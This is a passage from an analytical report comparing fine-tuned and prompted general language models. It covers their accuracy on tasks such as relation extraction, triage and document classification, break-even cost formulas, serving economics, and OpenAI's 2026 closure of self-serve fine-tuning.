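A prompt without examples is an unequal opponent for a model trained on thousands of labels. Šuppa and Kopčan therefore took 13 tasks on which Jev had fallen short and gave every method the same 500 labelled examples, plus a validation set for choosing between versions. They measured progress as the share of the gap that a method closed:

(new score − prompt-only score) ÷ (published score − prompt-only score)

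On a task that asks whether a social media post supports, opposes or is neutral towards a topic, Jev scored 60.7 with the plain prompt and the paper's method scored 81.2. With better questions, Jev scored 77.0, which closed about 80% of the gap. The table gives the median over all 13 tasks.

| Method, with 500 labels | Median share of gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the published score |
|---|---|---|
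| Jev with calibration | 23% | 0 |
| Jev with calibration and optimised questions | 72% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned small encoder, usually RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 59% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 |

Calibration corrects Jev's probabilities, for example when it chooses one label too often. The researchers optimised the questions with a search modelled on GEPA, the program that rewrites prompts after studying their failures. Their version could ask Jev several questions about each text and fit a small statistical model that turned the answers into a label. This helps because a question can be useful even when its answer isn't the label. For the hateful posts, asking whether the writer praises their own group could help find "Incitement to Violence". Standard GEPA closed only 35% to 40% of the gap on the eight tasks where they tried it.

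This approach falls between prompting and training. Jev's weights stayed fixed, but the company would still need labels to train at least a small formula applied to Jev's answers.

With equal labels, LoRA beat the optimised questions by 3.7 points on average. It was clearly ahead on six of the 13 tasks and clearly behind on none. That margin would justify a training run for some companies, but others would not notice it. The choice of base model made a bigger difference. On identical labels, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights closed 97% of the gap, while the much smaller encoders closed 59%. Better general models therefore also produce better fine-tuned ones, provided that someone releases the weights.

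The medians are rough estimates. The 95% interval around the 72% median runs from 41% to 97%, and the researchers developed their search on eight of the 13 tasks while they could see the test scores. They then ran the finished search on five further tasks, chosen by a fixed rule, and the median was again 72%. The figure of 500 labels is also too low because it leaves out the validation sets, which brought the total to between 876 and 1,500.

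When a general model's accuracy falls short, a cheaper way to use it is to accept its confident answers and send the rest to a person or a trained model. Companies can do this with Jev because it reports how confident it is. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this on six test sets where Jev was less accurate than the published figure. On three of them, the confident answers usually reached that figure and covered between 41% and 87% of the cases.

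### Where training wins by a wide margin

Relation extraction is the task of finding how two things in a text are connected, for instance that a person works for a company or was born in a town. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 9 points below a model trained for the task, and general models still trailed in 2026. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned five small models in 30 ways and tested them on nine benchmarks. On the general benchmarks, which draw on news, Wikipedia and web text, GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 score of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, while a tuned Qwen model with only half a billion weights reached 0.83. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much older kind of model, also beat GPT-5.4 and Claude, so the advantage came mostly from the training rather than the type of model.

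The margins varied on fiction and biography. On data labelled by people, a tuned model beat GPT-5.4 by 0.92 to 0.83. The largest lead was on a collection of fiction labelled by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A model trained on those labels learns to repeat GPT-4o's decisions, and GPT-5.4 may sometimes have been marked wrong when it was right. Both frontier models also had a minimal prompt without examples, and Christou and Tsoumakas warn against concluding that small models are inherently stronger.

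*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* also compares general and fine-tuned models, using news of political violence. Its data come from the Global Terrorism Database, which assigns each incident one or more of nine attack types. The fine-tuned models were trained on 170,623 incidents from before 2017, and the test used 2,000 later ones. The general models received the list of types and a description of the incident, but no definitions or examples.

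| Model | Accuracy | F1, averaged over attack types |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT (pretrained on conflict texts, then fine-tuned) | 79.7% | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT (general encoder, fine-tuned) | 75.8% | 0.58 |
| Llama with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | 72.9% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 65.9% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompt only | 61.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompt only | 56.5% | 0.49 |

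Every fine-tuned model beat every prompted one on accuracy. In the second column, which counts rare attack types as heavily as common ones, Gemini 3 Flash narrowly beat the fine-tuned ModernBERT, probably because ModernBERT had few training examples of the rare types. It saw 83,710 bombings and reached an F1 of 0.95 on them, but it saw only 613 hijackings and reached 0.37. A general model already has some knowledge of what a hijacking is. ConfliBERT, which its developers had first pretrained on 33 million tokens about armed conflict, did much better on the rare types, with 0.70 on hijackings. Specialised pretraining can therefore help where labels are scarce, even though Bloomberg's investment in it went wrong.

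*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) shows how much of a fine-tuned model's lead can come from the labelling scheme. Dobrovolskyi trained an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights on 78,358 examples to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical records, passwords and harmless files, with 51 subcategories. On 1,000 test documents, it chose the right category 95.0% of the time, while Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 75.4% and 79.9%.

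The same Qwen model scored 86.3% before fine-tuning, so training added about 9 points, and the rest of its lead over the commercial models was already there. Scores on the subcategories rose much more, from 19.0% to 48.2%. Without training, the models often made up subcategory names. GPT-5 did this repeatedly and got only 11.6% right. Software that rejected any name outside the list might recover some of those points without training. The most useful gain was in false alarms. The tuned model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless documents, while the commercial models flagged 22% to 63%, which would make them hard to use for routine screening.

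In Dobrovolskyi's second test, on 500 documents from public sources, the tuned model's lead narrowed to 93.8% against 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Five of the six sources had also supplied training data. The sixth, a set of 100 medical transcripts, was new to the tuned model, which labeled 82 of them correctly, while the untuned Qwen and the three commercial models in this test got all 100 right. The tuned model filed the other 18 under personal information, often noting that health privacy law protected them. That label is sensible for a medical transcript, but the scheme called for a different one.

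These three studies compare different models, which makes it hard to isolate what fine-tuning adds. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) avoids the problem by prompting and fine-tuning the same GPT model. The task was to sort Germans' written reasons for taking part in a survey. The model scored about 0.71 with worked examples in the prompt and 0.87 with fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from the categories for answers with no usable reason. Human coders have to decide when an answer is too vague to count as a reason, and a general model cannot work out how they made that decision. Fine-tuning added little on several of the other categories, where the prompt with examples already did well.

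### A near tie in materials science

The result is closer on *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 330 multiple-choice problems based on current research into materials for aircraft, chips, robots and fusion reactors. Each problem describes a real study and asks what the researchers found or what the evidence supports. A model scores one point for picking exactly the right options, half a point for picking only some of them, and nothing if it picks any wrong one. The models worked without tools or reference documents.

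Chen and colleagues raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, from 36.7% to 55.4% by training it further. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, scored 53.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%. Chen and colleagues first continued Qwen's pretraining on materials texts, giving more weight to those that helped it with problems that connect different scales, such as how a fibre's weave affects the strength of a finished part. They then fine-tuned it on examples, adding separate modules for atoms, for grains and fibres, and for whole components. Its average score on general benchmarks did not fall.

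The 1.7-point lead is well within the margin of error, since the 95% interval for Astra alone runs from 48.9% to 58.4%. The adapted model did better on problems about atoms and defects (57.5% to 51.1%), while Astra did better on the 24 problems about grains and fibres (47.9% to 35.3%).

The result is still striking, since the model started 17 points behind and the task calls for reasoning, but it is partly due to the test conditions. Chen and colleagues used their own benchmark to guide the training. Testing without documents also favours a model that has already learned from the field's papers, and Astra might have matched or beaten the trained model if it could have searched them. A company deciding whether to fine-tune would need to compare the trained model with a general model plus retrieval, which the main results leave out.

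### Where general models win

Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, compared fine-tuned and general models on different kinds of work for the same emergency patients. They took 2,083 cases from a hospital database and fine-tuned eight open-weight models, each with between 1 and 8 billion weights, on about 1,250 of the cases. The general models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked from instructions alone.

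The general models easily outperformed the tuned ones at naming the three most likely diagnoses from a patient's history and vital signs. Sonnet scored 74.4% overall and the best tuned model 68.8%. Sonnet named at least one correct diagnosis for 84.1% of patients, ten points more than any tuned model. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, and about 1,250 tuning cases can cover only a few of them, whereas a large general model has learned about many more from its pretraining text.

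On triage, however, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did better than Sonnet. Nurses grade urgency on a five-level scale, and the Qwen model matched the recorded level for 66.0% of patients, against 62.7% for Sonnet, a lead of about 14 patients in a test set of roughly 420. The prompt defined every level, so the fine-tuned model's advantage probably came from seeing how the hospital's nurses applied the definitions. When the researchers also accepted a level one step too urgent, Sonnet led by 82.5% to 80.6%. Neither approach was safe for the sickest patients. A fine-tuned Mistral model recognised 8 of the 33 who needed immediate life-saving treatment, and Sonnet recognised none.

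The tuned models were also better at choosing which specialists should see the patient, by 75.2% to 71.0%. The database had no record of the right specialists, so the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 work them out from the final diagnoses. Oddly, the tuned models predicted Sonnet's answers better than Sonnet did, although Sonnet had less information when making its predictions than when working out the answers.

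The performance of fine-tuned models drops most when the inputs differ from their training data. Companies increasingly use one model to grade another's answers. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained models to do this in English, Spanish and Basque. The training data were 100,000 answers with scores from 1 to 5, which GPT models had generated. Their first test used 500 answers made in the same way as the training data, and their second used 2,000 answers that people had scored. The results are correlations with the reference scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

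On the familiar data, a tuned model with 8 billion weights matched GPT-5.2 in English (0.84 each) and Spanish (0.82 each), and beat it in Basque by 0.81 to 0.70. On the unfamiliar data, GPT-5.2 did better in all three languages, scoring 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. An untuned open model with 70 billion weights scored 0.59, 0.48 and 0.42.

Fine-tuning even lowered the same open model's score on the unfamiliar English data, from 0.59 to 0.44. With each pass over the training data, the model gave the top mark more often. It agreed with people slightly more on how readable and concise an answer was, but less on whether the answer was logical and factually correct. A model with 8 billion weights improved from 0.30 to 0.39 after tuning, still far below the 0.59 that the first model scored untuned. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that a large untuned model is the better choice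 when a company has no suitable training data.

Small trained models can fail even more abruptly outside the field they were trained on. In the 2023 finance tests, a statistical model for finding names in financial agreements scored 83 when trained on financial agreements, but 17 when trained on text from another field. GPT-4 scored higher than 17 with no examples.

### Which tasks favour training?

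Fine-tuning helps most when the right answer depends on how one organisation chose to sort things, the scheme stays fixed and there are plenty of labelled examples. It is also more useful when there are hundreds of similar labels, because a prompt can't easily explain how they differ. General models do better when the answer follows from knowledge and reasoning that anyone could apply, when labels mean what they appear to mean, or when the inputs keep changing. The table compares the cases with this pattern. The triage and diagnosis results come from Zhang and colleagues, and "general" includes open models that weren't trained for the task.

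| Task | What the right answer depends on | Best trained | Best general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in general text | A fixed list of relations | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Conflict events | One database's nine categories | 79.7% | 65.9% |
| Security documents | One author's seven categories | 95.0% | 86.3% |
| German survey answers | How human coders treated vague answers | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Triage level | A public scale as nurses applied it | 66.0% | 62.7% |
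| Materials research | Field knowledge and reasoning | 55.4% | 53.7% |
| Diagnosis | Broad medical knowledge | 68.8% | 74.4% |
| Grading unfamiliar English answers | General judgment of quality | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Materials research is the worst fit for the pattern of general models doing better on reasoning tasks. It requires reasoning, yet a fine-tuned model with far less general ability matched the general model. Fine-tuning most likely supplied knowledge of the field, which a strong general model might also get through retrieval. General models have an advantage on reasoning tasks only if they have the facts they need.

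The clarity of the labels is a better guide than their number to how a general model will compare with a fine-tuned one. Jev beat a trained method at sorting papers into 53 subjects, because a subject name such as "astrophysics" is largely self-explanatory. It lost by 48.5 points at marking essays, even though there were only a few possible marks. The number of labels still matters at the extremes. Jev typically reached 87% of the published score on tasks with ten possible answers or fewer, and 61% on tasks with a hundred or more.

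The pattern is also more useful for explaining past results than for predicting new ones, because Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were plain. Jev matched the trained method on some tasks whose definitions referred to long annotation guidelines, and fell short on many that had no guidelines. A company will usually find out sooner whether a general model is good enough by testing a prompt on a few hundred of its own labelled cases.

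### How far can we trust these comparisons?

Most of the studies compare a fine-tuned model with a weak general-purpose one. The conflict study used cheap commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Dobrovolskyi tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and the emergency study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Only *FrontierMat* included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models would probably score higher on several of these tasks, particularly those where the older ones gave labels outside the permitted list. They are less likely to improve much on tasks that depend on unwritten conventions.

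General models were also usually tested without examples. In the conflict study, fine-tuning used 170,623 labelled incidents and prompting used none. Worked examples can make a large difference. In the German survey study, they raised the scores of two open models by 0.18. The 3.7-point gap in Šuppa and Kopčan's test, which gave both sides the same labels, is therefore a better estimate of what training adds than the leads of 14 or 15 points elsewhere. But that test used Jev, a decision model, and a frontier model with the same labels and time to reason might have done better or worse. A well-built prompt can also add a lot on exam questions, where Microsoft's Medprompt let GPT-4 beat a medically tuned model.

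Some of the differences between scores are noise. Šuppa and Kopčan treated each published score as exact, although another training run would have given a slightly different one. When they sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed. The reference labels also contain mistakes. Two reviewers rechecked 200 of Dobrovolskyi's documents and found that the label was wrong in 15 of the 25 cases where the tuned model disagreed with it. The tuned model scored 90.8% on the corrected sample. Christou and Tsoumakas reported the best of many tuned versions, which tends to overstate that version's performance.

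Benchmarks may also have been in the general models' training data, which would bias the results in those models' favor. The finance tests, the terrorism database and many of the 24 papers' data sets are public, and a model pretrained on the answers can repeat them. Šuppa and Kopčan did not check for this, but they noticed that Cloudflare's model did much better than Jev on several test sets built from data that its developers had used in their own evaluations. A trained model's win on old public data is therefore probably real, while a general model's win may partly reflect memorized answers. This is less likely for the emergency cases, because the hospital data are not public in the form the researchers used, and for some *FrontierMat* problems, which come from results that laboratories had not yet published. A company that tests models on its own unpublished records mostly avoids the problem.

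## When is a fine-tuned model cheaper to run?

If a fine-tuned model and a general one do a task equally well, a company can choose between them on cost. Fine-tuning costs more at the start and may cost less per request afterwards, so the choice depends on how many requests the company handles and how long it keeps the model. The comparison needs six numbers:

- F, the one-off cost of labelling examples and of engineers' time
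- M, the monthly upkeep, such as hosting, monitoring and retesting
- L, the useful life of the tuned model in months
- n, the number of requests per month
- g, the cost of one request to the general model
- s, the cost of one request to the tuned model

Over its life, the tuned model costs F + ML + nLs. The general model would cost nLg over the same months. At equal quality, fine-tuning pays if

nL(g − s) > F + ML

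F and M should include only what fine-tuning adds, so the labelled cases that a company needs for testing either model don't count.

Suppose F is $30,000, M is $2,000, L is 12 months and the tuned model saves one cent per request. The fixed costs come to $54,000 over the year, or $4,500 a month, so the company needs 450,000 requests a month to break even.

When quality differs, the sum needs a term for mistakes. Let e_g and e_s be the shares of requests that the general and tuned models get wrong, and c the average cost of a mistake. Fine-tuning then pays if

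nL[(g − s) + c(e_g − e_s)] > F + ML

If the tuned model makes three fewer mistakes per 100 requests than the general-purpose model, and each mistake costs 50 cents to fix, the saving per request rises from 1 cent to 2.5 cents and the break-even point falls to 180,000 requests. If it instead makes one more mistake per 100 requests, and each costs $1 to fix, the saving disappears and the tuned model never breaks even.

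### Why rapid model turnover works against fine-tuning

Suppose a better base model comes out and the company replaces its tuned model after six months. The fixed costs are then $42,000 over six months, or $7,000 a month, and break-even rises to 700,000 requests a month. A company with 500,000 requests a month would have gained $6,000 over the full year, but it loses $12,000 if it stops after six months, even though the tuned model worked equally well in both cases.

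A company may have to replace a model that still works because the provider is retiring the base model it is built on. It may also want to replace it because a new general model makes fewer mistakes or a price cut has removed the saving from tuning. A company that rents a general model only has to rerun its tests, as Logic did, while a company with a tuned model also has to pay for training.

Retraining doesn't cost all of F again, because the labels are reusable. If labels made up $20,000 of the $30,000, retraining on the new base model after six months would cost another $10,000. Break-even over the year would then be about 533,000 requests a month.

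A new release isn't always a reason to switch, either. Once the company has spent F, it should keep the tuned model as long as the monthly saving exceeds the upkeep. In the example, the saving exceeds the upkeep with only 200,000 requests a month. Turnover does the most harm to companies that haven't yet spent F, because they have to guess L.

### Why small models cost less to serve

Fine-tuning usually saves money by letting a small model do the work of a large one. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates what it costs to produce text from the properties of the hardware. To produce one token, a graphics processor (GPU) must read every weight from memory and perform about two arithmetic operations with each. It can do both at once, so the slower one sets the pace. When the model fits on one GPU and the prompt is short, the GPU time per token is

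max(pN ÷ bB, 2N ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the bytes the GPU can read per second, C the operations it can perform per second, and b the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU handles together. Both terms are proportional to N, so a model with a tenth of the weights needs a tenth of the GPU time.

Very large models cost more to run than their size suggests, because they need many GPUs that spend time waiting for one another. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 with 70 billion weights costs $0.52 per million tokens on eight GPUs. The version with 405 billion weights needs 31 GPUs and costs $6.54, almost 13 times as much for about six times the weights, and it produces text at half the speed.

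The formula helps explain why providers charge less for input than for output. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it must produce its answer one token at a time, which leaves the GPU's arithmetic units idle much of the time.

Batch size matters most to a company that runs its own model. All the requests in a batch share each read of the weights, and a provider can fill its batches with requests from thousands of customers. One company's model may sit idle most of the day while the company keeps paying for the GPU. At $2.50 an hour, a GPU costs about $1,825 a month, which belongs in M. If one GPU can keep up, that is 0.4 cents per request at 450,000 requests a month and 0.02 cents at 10 million.

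### Mastercard's transaction strings

Mastercard uses a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights in production to turn strings such as "SQ* WAL-MART #1234" into ten fields, including the merchant's name, street and city. The model's F1 score is 96.95%. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) tested how small a replacement could be. They fine-tuned eight models with LoRA on 6,125 labelled strings and measured their speed on a desktop workstation. The table gives the best result for six of the models.

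| Tuned model | Weights | F1 | Strings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.8% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 billion | 96.6% | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2 billion | 95.2% | 1.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8 billion | 94.8% | 1.86 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 93.9% | 2.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 87.4% | 4.09 |

Speed rose more slowly than Erdil's formula predicts. The smallest model has a thirtieth of Llama's weights but ran only eight times as fast, and halving the weights from 8 billion to 4 billion increased speed by only a fifth. Huang and colleagues processed only four strings at a time, so fixed delays probably took up much of the time. They conclude that lower memory use is a stronger reason than speed to choose the 4-billion model.

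All 23 training runs and their evaluations took about 657 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1,640 even at $2.50 an hour, a rate for a much faster chip. The labels probably cost more than the computing, since human experts worked out the right values for all 8,015 strings in the data set.

Models of this size needed fine-tuning. The best of the eight scored 75.8% without it, and tuning raised scores by 20.8 to 92.1 points. But the study did not test a frontier model with a good prompt, so it does not show that Mastercard needs a tuned model. The tuned models' scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best saved version from each run.

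Volume is the strongest argument for a small tuned model here. Payment systems generate billions of these strings a day. At a hundredth of a cent per call, a billion calls a day would cost $100,000 daily, enough to repay a large F within days.

### Walmart's survey answers

Labelling accounts for most of the cost in a comparison from the retailer Walmart. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) tests two models at sorting survey answers into 16 topics: RoBERTa, a small encoder, after fine-tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with prompts. The cost figures, which cover predictions for 10,000 answers, date from 2023, so they are useful mainly as history.

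| | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Time to predict | 12 minutes | 5.7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Cost | about $11,000 | $16 | $44 |

The $11,000 is an estimated cost for human labelling, and the GPT-3.5 figures are OpenAI's charges. At GPT-3.5's price of $16 per 10,000 answers, Walmart would have needed to process about 6.9 million answers to recover the cost of the labels, even with no upkeep. Putting 20 answers in each request cut GPT-3.5's cost to $4.80 per 10,000 and raised the break-even point to about 23 million answers.

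The error term changes this result. If 17 points of F1 meant 17 fewer mistakes per 100 answers, and each mistake cost five cents, the savings would cover the cost of the labels after about 1.1 million answers. This is only a rough guide, because F1 doesn't directly measure mistakes per 100 answers.

Using both models gave the best result. RoBERTa classified every answer, and GPT-3.5 was used only for those where RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. F1 reached 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of sending everything to GPT-3.5. Mathur and colleagues also propose using a general model to produce some of the training labels, which would reduce the largest item in F.

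### A cheap model that nobody tuned

A small model can also save money without any fine-tuning. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks that involve looking up records, checking constraints and submitting a decision. The tasks come in six levels, from following a plain instruction to planning many steps ahead. Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, passed 60.0% of its runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%.

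On an Apple desktop computer, Gemma cost 0.22 cents per passed task, about a fifteenth of GPT-5's 3.27 cents. It also took 16 seconds per passed task, compared with GPT-5's 41. The cost per passed task is the cost of a run divided by the pass rate, so it doesn't include whatever a failed task costs the company.

The two models tied on overall accuracy, but their results differed by level. On long planning, GPT-5 passed 10% of runs and Gemma passed none. On plain instructions, Gemma led by 100% to 80%, but all nine of GPT-5's failures came from one summarising task, where it used technical terms that the keyword checker didn't recognise. If GPT-5 had passed that task every time, it would have led by three points overall.

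The cost advantage also depends on the hardware. Karmakar and Chatterjee priced the desktop at $0.50 an hour and a cloud GPU at $2.50, and on the cloud GPU Gemma was only three times cheaper than GPT-5. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights cost 6.2 cents per passed task there, almost twice as much as GPT-5, because it reasoned at length and failed more often. These figures include only the cost of the seconds when the model is working. Keeping the desktop on all month costs $365, about as much as 18,000 runs of GPT-5.

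Providers' small models have since closed much of the cost gap. The study priced GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. If Luna used as many tokens as GPT-5, a run would cost between 0.10 and 0.16 cents, compared with 0.13 cents for Gemma on the desktop. The study did not test Luna, so its pass rate on these tasks is unknown.

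### What the price cuts of 2026 changed

In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure. GPT-6 Luna followed in September at half of GPT-5.6 Luna's reduced input price or less. Anthropic matched it in October with Claude Haiku 5.5, which, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, costs a tenth as much as the model it replaced, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

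Providers are aiming these models at tasks that companies used to fine-tune for. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) names classifying customer interactions as a job that becomes economical to run broadly. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists classification and customer support among Anthropic's intended uses for Haiku.

The next table applies the break-even formula to a request with 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. It keeps the illustrative fixed cost of $4,500 a month and assumes that the tuned model adds no cost per request, so the last column shows the lowest possible break-even point. The autumn 2026 prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Willison.

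| General model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per request | Break-even requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 1.6 cents | 281,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.8 cents | 563,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.4 cents | 1.1 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (replaced in October) | $1 / $5 | 0.2 cents | 2.3 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | 22.5 million |

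A company can therefore save one cent per request only if it would otherwise use a flagship model. Haiku 5.5 costs slightly more than the last row shows, because it splits text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 did and users can't turn off its reasoning, which adds to the output.

Renting a tuned model from a provider can cost more than renting a newer general one. OpenAI, which has closed fine-tuning to new users, charges existing customers $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for a tuned GPT-4.1 mini. The same request costs 0.15 cents on that model, more than seven times what it costs on GPT-6 Luna. At these prices, fine-tuning can't save money at any volume, because each request costs more on the tuned model.

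Prompt caching also reduces the advantage a fine-tuned model gets from needing fewer instructions. Suppose a bank sends GPT-6.2 Astra a 20,000-token guide to its complaint categories with each 500-token complaint, and gets back 100 tokens. At full price, each request costs 16.8 cents. OpenAI charges a twentieth of GPT-6.2 Astra's normal input price for stored text, which cuts the cost to 1.6 cents. Storing the guide costs 20 cents each time, but a bank with 450,000 complaints a month would spread that over about 300 complaints in half an hour, the shorter of the two storage periods on offer. Anthropic charges between 2.5% and 10% of the input price for stored text, depending on the model, and takes 50% off work that can wait.

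At these prices, fine-tuning has to pay for itself mostly by preventing mistakes. With GPT-6 Luna and the same stored guide, each complaint would cost 0.03 cents, or about $135 a month for the bank's 450,000 complaints. To recover $4,500 of fixed costs, a tuned model would have to save about $4,400 on mistakes. If a misfiled complaint costs $2 of staff time, the tuned model would have to file one more complaint in every 200 correctly. Šuppa and Kopčan measured a 3.7-point lead for trained models, which would be several times what the bank needs if each point meant one fewer mistake per 100 complaints.

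The bank could also improve accuracy by moving to a larger general model. GPT-6.2 Sol would cost it $1,800 a month, still less than the fixed costs of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the tuned model also beats that option, which is most likely on tasks with unwritten conventions.

### Speed, private data and control

Speed is one reason a company might run a small model even when it costs more. As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that a model's text generation speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model with a hundredth of the weights runs about ten times as fast. This matters when a customer is waiting at a till or on the phone.

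Providers also charge more for faster responses. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price. The fastest setting for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times from March 2027. A company that needs quick answers should use these higher prices for g, which lowers the break-even point.

Another reason is that laws, contracts or company policy can forbid sending some data off the company's premises, such as hospital records or the passwords that Dobrovolskyi's classifier looks for. OpenAI and Anthropic offer to process data within a chosen region for an extra 10%, but the data still go to someone else's computers. If that is not allowed, the company has to run an open-weight model itself.

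A company limited to models with a few billion weights doesn't necessarily need fine-tuning, as Gemma's results show, but fine-tuning is more valuable to it because it can't use a frontier model instead. The relevant comparison is the one at Mastercard, where training raised the best small model's score from 75.8% to 96.6%.

Private deployment also makes it easier to try new models. Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single workstation outside Mastercard's production systems, so they could test each new open-weight model as soon as it came out. Only the best ones move to the secured cluster that serves the company's products. Moving a model can change its results, so M includes retesting after a move. Twelve of the 14 versions they tested on a commercial hosting service stayed within about a point of their original scores, but the two versions of the Aya model lost 2.7 and 5.1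 points.

Finally, a company that holds a model's weights decides when to retire the model, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. If the company in the first example could rely on its model for two years, break-even would fall from 450,000 requests a month to 325,000. However, its model would not improve while general models did, and the company would need to keep good records. Huang and colleagues could not exactly reproduce Mastercard's production model because their file contained its answers but not its trained weights or settings.

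## Who still fine-tunes, and why did OpenAI stop offering it?

A company that rents a tuned model depends on its provider to keep running it. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told customers that it would close self-serve fine-tuning, the service that let them upload examples and train a private version of a GPT model. In October it set a date for switching off the last of these models.

### From one command to a closing date

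OpenAI opened fine-tuning to all GPT-3 customers in December 2021. A developer supplied a file of examples and typed one command, and OpenAI trained and ran the custom version. According to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), customers saw benefits with fewer than 100 examples, and quality rose by about the same amount each time they doubled the number. Viable, which turns customer feedback into reports, raised the accuracy of its summaries from 66% to 90%. Keeper Tax added about 500 examples a week and went from 85% to 93%.

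Rachel Lim, the lead engineer on the project, explained the demand in AIwire's *GPT-3 Made Better* (2021). For some customers, the difference between 85% and 95% accuracy determined whether anyone would pay for their product. A tuned model also didn't need examples in every prompt, so each request cost less. Both arguments depended on GPT-3's limits and weakened as general models became more accurate and long prompts became cheaper.

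In August 2023 OpenAI extended fine-tuning to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It reported that in early tests a tuned version could match GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. In April 2024 OpenAI predicted, in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), that "the vast majority of organizations will develop customized models". One of its examples was Indeed, a job site that had tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why a vacancy suited a particular person. The tuned model needed 80% fewer tokens in its prompt, and Indeed went from under one million messages a month to about 20 million.

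OpenAI added fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, charging $25 per million training tokens (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). At that price, three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would have cost $37.50, probably much less than labelling the examples.

In 2025 OpenAI gave customers access to reinforcement fine-tuning on its reasoning model o4-mini. Accordance, a tax and accounting company, used it to improve its model's performance by 40%, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*. OpenAI also offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their training data, which it could use to improve its own models. In October, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that dozens of customers were privately testing the same method on GPT-5 "before wider release", but OpenAI never released it more widely.

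OpenAI then closed the service in stages. The dates below come from the OpenAI notice and an earlier version of it, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Training by organisations that had never fine-tuned |
| July 2, 2026 | Training by organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
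| January 6, 2027 | All new training |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their tuned versions |

A company that trains GPT-4.1 mini on the last permitted day will be able to use the result for eight days. In its May notice, OpenAI promised only to keep tuned models running until it retired their base models. On October 14 it announced that it would retire them in January, which gave customers three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. Some customers may be able to keep a model running longer by buying dedicated capacity. For everyone else, OpenAI recommends replacing all four models with GPT-6 Luna, its budget model, without tuning.

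### Why did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI told developers in an email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

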